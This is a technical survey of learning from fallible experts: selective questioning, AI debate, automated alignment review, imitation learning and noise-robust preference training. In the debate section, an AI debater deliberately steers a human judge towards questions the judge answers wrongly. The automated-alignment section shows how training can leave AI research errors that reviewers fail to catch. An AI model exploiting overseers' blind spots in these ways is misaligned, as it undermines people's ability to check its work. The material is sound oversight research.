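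The research still had some value, as participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute asks whether weighting people's judgements by their confidence, or pooling several people's judgements, would reduce systematic error. Differences in confidence could help a learner decide which verdicts to doubt. But if most people become more confident in the same wrong answer, a confidence-weighted vote will still choose it.

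## Does choosing the questions lead the learner to the expert's mistakes?

If the expert makes the same mistake each time a question is repeated, the learner has to ask different questions, and an active learner chooses which ones. Testing the expert beforehand may therefore underestimate how often they will be wrong. Suppose a birdwatcher labels 1,000 photographs drawn at random from a collection and gets 990 right. The learner will ask about the photographs it can't classify confidently, and the birdwatcher may find these harder too.

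### From 1% to 100%

Let P(x) be the frequency of question x among ordinary questions, and Q(x) its frequency among the questions that the learner selects. If the expert is wrong on x with probability η(x), the error rate on ordinary questions is α = Σ P(x)η(x). Suppose that selection makes no question more than K times as frequent, so Q(x) ≤ K · P(x). The error rate on the selected questions then satisfies

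Σ Q(x)η(x) ≤ K · Σ P(x)η(x) = Kα.

With α = 1%, the error rate can rise to 10% at K = 10, 50% at K = 50 and 100% at K = 100. It reaches these limits when the learner puts all the extra weight on questions the expert gets wrong.

Large values of K are common. A learner that picks at random from the 10% of questions it finds most informative has K = 10. When a learner searches for a threshold on a line, K doubles each time it halves the remaining interval, reaching 128 after seven halvings. If nothing limits K, the expert can have a tiny error rate on ordinary questions and still get every selected question wrong.

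If a learner makes a few questions far more frequent and barely changes the rest, K overstates how much the error rate can rise. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound that depends on typical changes in frequency. If M is the average of (Q/P)² over ordinary questions, the error rate on selected questions is at most √(αM). With α = 1% and M = 4, the bound is 20%.

The expert's error rate on the chosen questions can rise to 100% only if the errors follow no probabilistic rule. Under the other three noise assumptions, the expert's error rate on any yes/no question is at most one half, so it stays within that limit even if the learner seeks out borderline questions. Choosing the questions can also lower the error rate, if the learner happens to prefer ones the expert finds easy.

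### What happened with paid annotators

*An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much the rate rises in practice. The researchers paid freelancers to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections: news articles by topic, complaints about financial products by type of product, and film plots by genre. Nine or ten people labelled every text in a collection, so the researchers could replay the stored answers to learners that select texts in different ways. One learner picked texts at random. Another picked the texts for which its predictions were spread most evenly over the possible labels. Both sent each text to a randomly chosen annotator.

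| Collection | Right answers, random texts | Right answers, most uncertain texts |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 71% | 66% |
| Complaints | 72% | 67% |
| Film plots | 57% | 50% |

In each collection, the error rate was about a sixth higher on the texts the learner was uncertain about. Some texts do seem to be hard for both the annotators and the learner, but the increase is tiny compared with the worst case. The estimate is also rough, because the number of right answers varied widely between rounds of about 20 questions, and texts that annotators declined to label probably count as errors.

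Two other learners did not show the same pattern. One chose texts only for variety. Compared with random texts, its annotators were right more often on news articles (75%) but slightly less often on complaints (70%) and film plots (54%). The other combined variety with uncertainty, and its annotators were right about as often as on random texts in all three collections. The extra errors therefore seem to come from choosing by uncertainty alone. On the news articles, the classifier trained on uncertain texts did poorly, especially when the learner could request more labels per round.

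The data also include questions that are dangerous for a learner to select, because all ten annotators got them wrong. There are 89 of these among the 3,000 news articles. One reported that currency traders had become more pessimistic about the dollar. Its label in the dataset is "World", but nine annotators chose "Business" and one chose "Sports". The label is debatable, but if it is the target, the learner can't get it from any of these annotators. The 89 articles make up 3% of the collection, so a learner would have to select them at about 34 times their natural rate to ask about nothing else. A learner that only prefers uncertain texts is unlikely to do that.

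### When a debater looks for the mistakes

Someone who benefits from a wrong answer may deliberately choose questions that the expert gets wrong. In *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to check directly, two AI systems argue before a human judge. They break a large claim into smaller ones until they reach questions that the judge can answer. Because the debaters decide which questions the judge sees, one defending a false claim can steer the argument towards a question that the judge gets wrong.

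Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a defence in 2025. It assumes that the human is wrong on an unknown set of questions, at most a share α of the total. In the debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob picks a set of questions, also at most a share α of the total. Whenever the debate reaches a question in his set, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other.

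Alice can then win only with an argument that holds up whatever Bob does to those answers. The human's real mistakes are one of the sets Bob could have picked, so such an argument also holds up against them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists. Irving suspected that a similar result holds for debaters with limited power, but was not confident of it.

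This test is demanding because a claim that depends on a few specific facts fails it, even if the human knows those facts perfectly well. Claims with broad, redundant support pass. Suppose there are a million equally frequent questions and α is 1%, so Bob may overwrite 10,000 answers. If Alice's argument rests on 100 particular answers, Bob can overwrite all of them. If it rests on a majority vote among 30,000 answers that all agree, Bob would have to change 15,000, which is more than he is allowed.

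A commenter on the proposal illustrated this with an extreme case, in which the judge always knows whether a given computer program will eventually stop and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny share of the judge's answers about all programs bear on that one, so Bob can overwrite all the relevant answers. Alice then wins only if it can prove the claim without the judge. This assumes that Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after hearing the claim.

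### Which questions does α describe?

Irving's more basic objection to the proposal was that the share α is undefined until someone specifies a distribution of questions. There are at least two candidates. The *natural* distribution might consist of the questions people normally receive, while the *induced* distribution consists of the questions trained debaters put to the human.

A low error rate on natural questions does not make the debate safe, because debaters might learn to ask strange questions that rarely come up otherwise, most of them within the 1% that people get wrong. The arithmetic of K applies here too, and the debaters have every reason to make K large. Using the induced distribution, meaning the distribution of questions the debaters actually ask, avoids this problem, and researchers can easily observe it from the debaters' behaviour. But they would still have to assume that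 people are seldom wrong on those questions, and further training could change which questions the debaters ask.

Irving also tried to make the overwriting rule workable, on the assumption that everyone knows the right distribution. Bob's set of questions is much too large to write down. A saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, therefore takes its place:

1. The debaters receive the claim, and the organisers save a copy of Bob at that moment.
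2. The organisers draw sample questions from the agreed distribution and ask Cliff whether it rejects the human's answer to each one. They reset Cliff after every question, so that no decision depends on earlier ones.
3. They check that Cliff rejects no more than about a share α of the sample.
4. Alice and Bob hold the debate, and Bob may overwrite an answer only if Cliff rejects it.

With α = 1%, a sample of 1,000 questions allows roughly 10 rejections, so a Cliff that rejected 5% would be detected after about 50. The scheme's weakness is that Cliff must work out in advance which answers Bob will need to overwrite anywhere in the debate. Irving considered building Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but did not see how. Different branches of the argument can lead to the same question, so the organisers cannot simply divide the allowance α among them.

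Cliff's sample limits how much Bob may overwrite, but it does not test whether the human is wrong on at most a share α of questions. Another comment asked how anyone could test that when many of the questions have no known answers.

A reply included two suggestions. The first is to put more resources into answering a sample of questions, for example by giving teams of specialists more time, and to treat their answers as a better standard. This requires knowing the distribution to sample from, which is hard, according to the reply. It also misses any mistakes that the specialists share with the judge. The second, described in the reply as an option that "isn't amazing", is to raise α until debate stops being useful for the task at hand and then lower it slightly. This finds the largest error rate the method can guard against while remaining useful, which may still be smaller than the human's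 real error rate.

### When training removes only the visible mistakes

Selection can have the same effect without a deceptive debater. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research how to make other AI systems safe, with people reviewing the results. Training rewards the agents for work that reviewers approve and penalises the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

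Suppose a batch of reports contains 90 plain mistakes and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the plain ones and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 86.5 of the 100 on average and seem reliable. If training then removes every plain mistake, the same reviewers catch only 10% of the mistakes that remain, although their skill has not changed. An estimate of their reliability made before the training is now far too high.

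The reports in this example have still improved, because the number of undetected mistakes has fallen from 13.5 to 9. Concentration alone makes the reviewers' record misleading without making the work worse. The work gets worse if training also makes subtle mistakes more common, perhaps because convincing but wrong arguments earn approval. With 30 subtle mistakes, reviewers would miss 27, twice as many as at the start.

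Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research, but they do not measure how often this happens. They suggest experiments on tasks that only specialists can judge easily, so that the specialists' verdicts would show which mistakes ordinary reviewers miss. They also see value in breaking a hard judgement into smaller ones, as debate does, if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole. In that case, choosing the questions would lead the learner away from the expert's mistakes.

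### Asking along the learner's own path

The strongest theoretical case for choosing questions comes from tasks with many steps, where one early mistake can lead to errors in all the later steps. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that imitates an expert through H steps. At each step the expert follows the right policy with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The learner's goal is to match how the expert would act without the noise.

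One option is to learn from recordings of the expert at work. If the expert gets each step wrong with probability η = 0.2 and the task has 31 steps, only about one recording in a thousand is free of mistakes. After a mistake, the expert may be in a situation that never arises on the right path, so the rest of the recording is little help in learning what to do on that path. The late steps of the right path appear in very few recordings.

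Alternatively, the learner can perform the task itself and ask the expert at every step what to do next. A wrong answer then gives the learner one wrong training example but doesn't change where it goes next, because the learner follows its own policy.

For recordings, the number of examples needed for a tolerated inaccuracy ε is at most about

(1 + ηκ) · (1 − η)^(−(H+2)) · ln N/ε,

where N is the number of candidate policies and κ limits how much more probable the noise can make an action than the policies do. Inaccuracy here means a distance between the two distributions of behaviour. For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, κ = 1. At η = 0.2 and H = 31, the power of 1 − η is about 1,580, and the whole factor in front of ln N/ε is about 1,900. Sriraman and colleagues also construct cases where noise hides differences between policies by a factor of at least about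 250, up to a constant. The exponential growth is therefore real, although the exact factor is uncertain.

Two bounds hold for a learner that asks questions along its own path. The general bound grows with H² instead of exponentially. The other does not depend on H, but it requires that the right policy has a single right action in each situation and that the noise does not make any wrong action too likely. The table gives the bounds for η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, as multiples of ln N and without constants. In the last row, the noise is spread evenly over seven actions.

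| How the learner gets its answers | 31 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| From recordings | 19,000 | 92 billion |
| On its own path, general bound | 150,000 | 1.6 million |
| On its own path, one right action per step | 17 | 17 |

At 31 steps, the general bound for the learner's own path is larger than the bound for recordings, partly because it grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Using the learner's own path has a very large advantage only for longer tasks or under the stronger assumptions.

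NAIL, the method behind the general bound, resembles the weighted search used for coin-flip errors. It keeps a weight for every candidate policy, performs the task with a policy drawn according to the weights, and queries the expert about each step. It then raises the weight of the policies that best predict the expert's noisy answers.

These theorems assume that the expert errs with the same probability η in every situation, including those the learner reaches only by making mistakes. Under that assumption, the learner's choice of questions cannot lead it to situations where the expert errs more often. The experiments do not make this assumption, so they are more informative.

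### A teacher that fails off the path

In the first experiment, one small language model taught another to add 31 numbers modulo 7 by writing down each running total. Sriraman and colleagues made the teacher's answers random once the running totals contained a mistake. With η = 0.2, fewer than 0.3% of recordings were entirely correct. A learner trained on more than a million recordings learned nothing, while two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

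*On-policy distillation*, the standard technique for asking questions along the learner's own path, also failed, so following that path was not enough by itself. This technique samples each step from the learner's current probabilities, so the learner often makes an early mistake and then asks about totals that are already wrong. The NAIL versions always take the learner's most probable step. Once the right first total is the most probable one, the learner can get useful answers about the second, and so on down the list. A little randomness in the steps did no harm, but a lot hurt both versions.

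One version of the standard technique stayed near chance even when the teacher's η was zero. This teacher never made a mistake on its own path, but after the student's first error it gave random digits, which were wrong six times out of seven. Testing the teacher on its own recordings would have shown an error rate of 0% and given no information about the answers the student would receive. The researchers designed this failure and call their noise model pessimistic, but a human expert may also give poor advice about a situation that no competent person would get into.

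The second experiment used school-level mathematics problems. The teacher was a language model whose output could be made more random. It solved about 60% of the test problems at its normal setting and none at the noisy setting. The student solved 9% before training. With the noisy teacher, learning from recordings and standard distillation both left the student at 0%, while NAIL raised it above 9%. Evidently, a teacher that never finishes a problem correctly can still give useful hints about the next word. With the normal teacher, every method that asked the teacher about the student's own attempts did much better than learning from recordings.

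Both teachers were models, so these results do not show how people behave when a learner asks them about its own half-finished attempts.

### Chosen and random questions in simulations

Most studies that compare chosen questions with random ones simulate the expert. An early example, *Active Clustering with Model-Based Uncertainty Reduction* (Xiong, Johnson and Corso, 2014), grouped photographs of faces and dogs by asking whether two photographs belong together. The learner picks the photograph whose placement should most reduce its uncertainty, then compares it with members of the groups found so far. When 2% of the simulated answers were wrong, the learner improved more slowly but still did much better than the other methods. Answers about random pairs made the grouping worse than no answers at all.

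The 2% figure was realistic for these tasks, since earlier studies had found online workers erred on about 1.2% of questions about faces and 1.9% about leaves. But the simulated errors were equally likely on every pair, so the learner's choice of questions could not steer it toward the expert's mistakes.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests less convenient kinds of noise. Its motivating example is a person deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney. When an earlier study repeated some comparisons of this kind, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time, and they seemed to vary more on the comparisons they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who weigh up to 15 features of each case, and tested two active learners against random questioning, with at most 50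 comparisons.

The result depended on where the noise came from:

- When noise affected only the final choice, so that close comparisons produced the most errors, a Bayesian learner beat random questioning after as few as 20 comparisons, even with heavy noise. A simpler learner that asks about the comparison nearest its current dividing line lost its advantage as the noise grew.
- When the weights themselves varied from one comparison to the next, neither active learner did better than random questioning at almost any level of noise.
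- When the person's preferences changed abruptly after 20 or 30 comparisons and there were ten features, both active learners did as badly as random questioning or worse. They had chosen their questions to suit answers that no longer applied. With five features the Bayesian learner recovered.

The two learners in the first case probably differ because they measure a question's usefulness differently. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of measure as the Bayesian learner, in a task where people say whether words are positive or negative. For a neutral word such as "table", every candidate classifier might predict a 50% chance of "positive". The answer is then as uncertain as possible, but it carries no information about which candidate is right. For another word, half the candidates might predict 90% and the other half 10%. The average prediction is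 still 50%, but the answer now carries 0.53 bits of information. A learner that uses only the average cannot distinguish the two words. This may also explain why the uncertain texts in Totakura and colleagues' study had more errors.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues simulated annotators using the spread of scores that real people had given each word, so the noise was larger on some words than on others. To classify 75% of words correctly, the learner needed more than 2,000 labels if the words were random, but about 1,300 if it chose them. When it asked annotators to rank four words at a time and mark where the positive ones end, it needed 315 random rankings or 196 chosen ones. Choosing the questions therefore reduced the number needed by at least a third in both cases.

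This measure protects the learner only from noise that the learner's model of the expert includes. It steers the learner away from words on which the model predicts people will waver, but not from words on which people are consistently wrong, because those answers look informative.

Simulated experts may also differ from people in ways that matter here. When Totakura and colleagues replaced the people who labeled their news articles with ten machine-learning models, the resulting classifiers were less accurate than those trained on human answers, and most methods stopped improving or got worse as they collected more labels.

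### Tests with people who answer live

In two recent studies, people answered the chosen questions. Both studies concern robots that learn what someone wants by asking which of two routes or movements is better. *CRED* (2026) tests a method that designs the surroundings for each comparison. For each task, participants answered six questions generated by this method and six by each of two alternatives. In a navigation task where the robot could cut across grass, the median correlation between the learned reward function and the true one was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for the alternatives. Participants also found this method's questions easier to judge and reported less mental effort.

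The informative questions were apparently no harder for these participants to answer. The reward function could be better because participants made fewer mistakes, because the comparisons were more informative, or both, and the correlations do not distinguish between these explanations.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to lower the expert's error rate by changing which questions the robot asks. The robot first learns from demonstrations, but people giving demonstrations attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Someone showing a robot how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to a person. If the robot mistakes this neglect for a preference, it uses its first questions to correct that mistake. Their method discards what the demonstrations suggested about the neglected aspects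 and keeps the rest, so the robot asks mainly about the distance to the person.

The robot also tells people what to look at when they compare two movements. To represent this, Merker and colleagues add an attention term to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of preferring movement A to movement B becomes

1/(1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢdᵢ)),

where dᵢ is the difference between A and B on aspect i, wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention the person gives it. At βᵢ = 0 the person ignores the aspect. After an explanation, the robot sets β to zero for everything except the aspects it asked about.

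In simulations, discarding the misleading beliefs improved on standard active learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, discarding these beliefs and using the explanations each brought the learned reward function significantly closer to the true one, and combining them helped more than either alone.

The attention term can introduce a mistake. If the robot asks someone to judge only the distance to the person, but one of the two movements also tips the mug, they may reject that movement because the coffee would spill. The robot would then treat the answer as a judgment about distance. It can reduce this risk by showing movements that differ only in distance.

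## Does the learner need to know the error rate?

Majority voting over independent answers works at any error rate below one half, so a learner can often settle a yes/no question without knowing the rate. It needs the rate to decide when it has asked enough times, and to work out how strongly the expert prefers one option to another.

Training AI systems on human preferences is a test case for this question, because the learner has to infer how strong people's preferences are from comparisons that are sometimes wrong. Some researchers have assumed a fixed error rate, while others have tuned it, estimated it for each question or looked for methods that don't need it.

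### How comparisons train a model

A person sees two responses to the same request and picks the better one. In the standard method, a *reward model* gives each response a score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the first response with probability σ(h), where h is its score minus the other's and σ is the logistic function. If h is the score of the response the person picked minus the score of the other, training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss

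−ln σ(h).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when the chosen response scores 3 points higher. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses while staying close to its starting point.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. As Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, explain, the language model's own probabilities provide the scores. A response's score is

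β · ln(probability now / probability before training),

where the constant β, unrelated to the earlier ones, controls how far the model may drift. The loss is the same as before. With β = 0.1, suppose training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other. Then h is 0.1 · ln 4, or about 0.14, and the model predicts that the person prefers the first response 53% of the time.

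Both methods widen the gap in favour of whichever response the person marked as better, even if the person pressed the wrong button.

### A fixed chance of a random answer

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games this way. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the gap in value grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people would still slip at a constant rate on obvious comparisons, so they assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of all random answers are right, which makes the error rate at least 5% on every comparison:

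P(person prefers A) = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(h).

The extra term limits the effect of a single mistaken answer. Suppose the scores differ by 10 and someone chooses the worse clip. Under plain Bradley–Terry, that answer has a probability of about 0.00005 and a loss of 10, so training can reduce the loss a lot by shrinking the gap. With the extra term, the probability is about 0.05 and the loss is 3, and the loss would stay near 3 if the gap were twice as large. Christiano and colleagues assumed the 10% figure and did not test its effect when they removed other parts of their method one at a time.

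Their results allow a rough check. In the Atari games, a set of human answers was often about as useful as a set 40% smaller from a simulated expert who never erred. The value of an answer is proportional to λ², so independent errors alone would explain this if λ² were 0.6, which corresponds to η ≈ 0.11. Christiano and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including inconsistency between contractors and their uneven pace of work, so the rate of independent errors may have been lower.

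### What a 10% error rate costs

Testing many learning methods with real people is too slow, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides a benchmark with six simulated teachers. One never errs, one follows Bradley–Terry, and one reverses 10% of its answers at random. Of the other three, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and one marks similar clips as equally good. Two leading methods learned fairly well from the teachers that gave correct answers, skipped pairs or declared ties, but often did poorly with the Bradley–Terry teacher and the one that reversed 10% of its answers.

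Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, cite the benchmark as showing a 20% loss of performance at a 10% error rate for PEBBLE, one of the two methods. They also ran their own tests of a learner based on PEBBLE, with these average scores over five runs:

| Task | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
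| Walking | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| Humanoid standing up | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |

At a 10% error rate, the score fell by 29% for the pole, 5% for walking and 20% for the humanoid. The humanoid's scores varied so much between runs that its drop could be due to chance. Even so, the same error rate does much more harm in some tasks than in others.

### Correcting the loss

If the learner knows η, it can remove the effect of the errors on average. Let L(given) be the loss for the recorded answer and L(opposite) the loss if the person had chosen the other response. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues train on

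[(1 − η) · L(given) − η · L(opposite)]/(1 − 2η).

At η = 0.1, this is 1.125 · L(given) − 0.125 · L(opposite).

To find its average, write L₊ for the loss on the right answer and L₋ for the loss on the wrong one. The recorded answer is right with probability 1 − η, and the corrected loss is then [(1 − η)L₊ − ηL₋]/(1 − 2η). It is wrong with probability η, and the two losses then trade places. The average is

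{[(1 − η)² − η²] · L₊ + [η(1 − η) − η(1 − η)] · L₋}/(1 − 2η).

The terms with L₋ cancel, and (1 − η)² − η² equals 1 − 2η, so the average is exactly L₊. With enough data, the learner trains as if every answer were right.

The correction cannot restore the information lost to errors. The bound that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove for DPO implies that the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as it would without errors, which is 1.6 times as many at η = 0.1 and 25 times at η = 0.4. Since 1 − 2η is the margin λ, this is the same 1/λ² factor as for majority voting. At η = 0.4, the corrected loss is 3 · L(given) − 2 · L(opposite), so a single answer has a large effect and the learner needs many answers for the errors to balance out.

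### What a wrong guess does

Suppose the true rate is η but the learner assumes g. Averaging as before gives

[(1 − η − g) · L₊ + (η − g) · L₋]/(1 − 2g).

With a true rate of 0.2 and an assumed rate of 0.3, this average is 1.25 · L₊ − 0.25 · L₋. Because L₋ has a negative weight, the learner can reduce the average by increasing its loss on the wrong answer. For the logistic loss, L₋ = L₊ + h, so the average is L₊ − 0.25h, which falls without limit as the gap h grows and the learner becomes more overconfident.

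If the learner assumes an error rate of 0.1 instead, the average is 0.875 · L₊ + 0.125 · L₋. The correction is too weak, so the learner trains as if 12.5% of the answers were still wrong.

Neither guess makes the learner favour the wrong answer, because L₊ has the larger weight for every g below one half. The guess does change how strong a preference the learner infers. The table assumes that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model, that a further 20% of their answers are reversed at random, and that the learner has unlimited answers to the comparison.

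| True value gap | Inferred, assuming no reversals | Assuming 10% | Assuming 20% | Assuming 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.65 | 3 | no limit |
| 5 | 1.36 | 1.90 | 5 | no limit |

A learner that ignores the reversals can hardly distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, which matters when it has to weigh one goal against another. If people value avoiding a dangerous response at 5 and getting a detailed one at 1, the learner infers a ratio of about 2.4 to one instead of five to one.

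The formula that Christiano and colleagues used gives the same inferred gaps if the learner replaces 0.05 with the assumed rate g. However, the formula's loss levels off as the gap grows, so overestimating g pushes scores less strongly towards extremes.

In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues try several values for the assumed error rate and compare the resulting models on held-out data. The held-out answers contain errors too, but independent errors at a fixed rate η do not change which model looks best. If a model is right on a fraction *a* of comparisons, it agrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)*a* of the recorded answers, and this fraction rises with *a*.

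They did this with Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" data, comparisons of chatbot responses whose true error rate nobody knows. Of the rates from 0.1 to 0.4 that they tried, 0.1 worked best. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the corrected loss improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, against 46% for ordinary DPO. But accuracy on held-out comparisons depends only on which response gets the higher score, so it is a weak check on the size of the gaps between scores, which a wrong rate distorts most.

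### Label smoothing

*Label smoothing* is a common alternative that treats every answer as slightly doubtful. It uses the loss

(1 − s) · L(given) + s · L(opposite),

where s is a small constant. The second term has a plus sign, while in the corrected loss it has a minus sign. Smoothing therefore does not undo the errors. If η and s are both 0.2, the average is 0.68 · L₊ + 0.32 · L₋, as if 32% of the answers were wrong.

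Smoothing can still help by making the model less likely to memorise individual answers. With s = 0.2, the loss on a recorded answer is smallest when the model gives that answer a probability of 80%, so greater certainty raises the loss. No value of s between 0 and one half can cause the runaway gaps that an overestimated error rate can.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compared the approaches by training a small language model to write positive film reviews. They reversed 40% of the comparisons and told the learner this rate. Another model scored the finished reviews, with these averages:

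| Training data and loss | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No reversed answers | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% reversed, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% reversed, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% reversed, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss did best with both methods, while smoothing helped one and hurt the other. The test suited the correction because the errors were random and occurred at a known rate, and the researchers had removed comparisons between reviews of similar quality. Lee and colleagues found that smoothing helped only marginally when their simulated teacher made mistakes 10% of the time.

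Protecting against errors also hurts performance when there are few of them. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested DPO and two robust variants on turning written priorities for health workers into reward functions. Without added noise, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 55%, against 40% and 35% for the variants. At the lower of two noise levels, DPO fell to 45%, while the variants reached 55% and 64%. The win rates are hard to compare across noise levels because the opponents came from the training data. But the method that did best within each level depended on the amount of noise, so even a rough estimate of the error rate would be useful.

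### Discarding or down-weighting suspect answers

A learner can try to identify which answers are wrong instead of applying the same correction to all of them. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes several methods for doing this, including one that filters the data repeatedly and one that weighs each recorded answer against its reverse.

Bayes' rule shows how such a weighting might work. Suppose the model gives a recorded answer a probability of only 2%. If η = 0.1, the chance that the answer is right is

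(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98),

or about 16%, and the learner can reduce its weight accordingly. If η were 0.01, the chance would be 67%. The learner therefore still needs the error rate, as well as a model that is already fairly good. If the model is wrong and the person is right, the learner reduces the weight of the very answers that could correct it.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, drop the labels that fit worst with those of similar responses. Their learner matches only a fraction κ of the labels to its predictions, and someone has to choose κ, which amounts to guessing how many labels are wrong. The method can also discard a correct label on an unusual response.

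Xie and colleagues' method, *hypothesis space batch cutting*, requires only a cap on the number of errors. The learner starts with a large set of possible reward functions and repeats three steps:

1. It samples several reward functions from those that remain.
2. It picks ten pairs of movements on which these functions disagree, and asks the expert to compare each pair.
3. It removes every reward function that contradicts too many of the ten answers.

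If step 3 removed every function that contradicted any answer, one wrong answer would permanently eliminate the true reward function. The learner therefore assumes that at most a fraction γ of the answers in each batch are wrong. With γ = 0.2 and batches of ten answers, it keeps every function that agrees with at least eight. The true function remains as long as no batch contains more than two errors, whatever pattern the errors follow.

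At a 30% error rate, this learner scored 19% lower on the pole task than it did without errors, 9% lower on walking and 21% lower on the humanoid. The scores of the learner based on PEBBLE fell by 70%, 38% and 35% on the same tasks. Xie and colleagues set γ to the true error rate in these runs. They also tested wrong values on the walking task with 20% errors, where performance fell sharply at γ = 0 and hardly changed at γ = 0.3. Overestimating the error rate is therefore safer than underestimating it here, although Xie and colleagues expect an overestimate to increase the number of questions because each batch removes fewer functions.

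However, a cap on the errors in each batch is a stronger assumption than an average error rate. If each answer is wrong independently with probability 0.2, a batch of ten contains more than two errors 32% of the time. With γ = 0.2, the true reward function would survive ten batches only about 2% of the time. To keep it with 99% probability, the learner would have to allow six errors per batch, and a function with random predictions would then usually pass a given batch. Larger batches help because the share of errors varies less. With batches of 100, a cap of about one third would be enough.

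### Estimating the rate from agreement

The simplest way to measure the error rate is to ask questions with known answers. With 100 such questions and a true rate of 0.1, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03. If nobody knows the right answers, the learner can look at how often two people agree.

Suppose two annotators err independently with the same probability η on yes/no questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is

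A = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

Since 2A − 1 equals (1 − 2η)², the solution below one half is

η = (1 − √(2A − 1))/2.

If they agree 82% of the time, 2A − 1 is 0.64, its square root is 0.8, and η is 0.1.

Shared errors make this estimate too low. If the two annotators' errors have correlation r, the probability of agreement becomes 1 − 2η(1 − η)(1 − r). Annotators who are each wrong 20% of the time also agree on 82% of questions if r is about 0.44. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, so the estimated error rate is zero.

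Differences of opinion, by contrast, make the estimate too high. Two people who never make a mistake but have different preferences on 18% of comparisons also agree 82% of the time. The formula would then give a 10% error rate when the true rate is zero.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

Published measurements of preference data vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspect labels in five datasets:

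| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share of labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

These are not confirmed errors. HH-RLHF is the "helpful and harmless" data for which an assumed rate of 0.1 worked best in DPO. The difference may partly be because Pan and colleagues study labels for single responses. A mediocre response can beat a bad one and lose to a good one without anybody making a mistake, so checking one response at a time may flag many correct comparisons. If each label in SHP had an independent 47.8% chance of being wrong, two annotators would agree only 50.1% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

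Other studies look at consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed chatbot ratings by comparing the scores each annotator gave to pairs of similar requests. In one dataset, PRISM, the typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points for more than half of the pairs. In another, PluriHarms, they differed by that much for about a third. These are not error rates either, since the requests were similar rather than identical and a 15-point difference need not change which response someone prefers.

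*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions from disagreement caused by differences in people's beliefs and experience. The first kind is noise, which researchers can reduce by fixing the mistakes or improving the task. They should keep and study the second kind, which the paper calls signal.

A learner that mistakes disagreement for error can miss a minority's preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer short answers, 30% prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. If the learner assumes an error rate of 0.3, it calculates the share who prefer short answers as (0.7 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 1, and so treats every choice of a long answer as a mistake.

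*ToxiREX* (2026) shows that much apparent disagreement can disappear on review. Annotators answered several questions about toxic comments, then reviewed the cases where they had differed. They initially gave exactly the same answer on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where both answers were equally correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. In most of the remaining cases, they still disagreed but recognised the other answer as a valid reading. The labels concern toxicity, so the shares may differ for preferences between chatbot responses.

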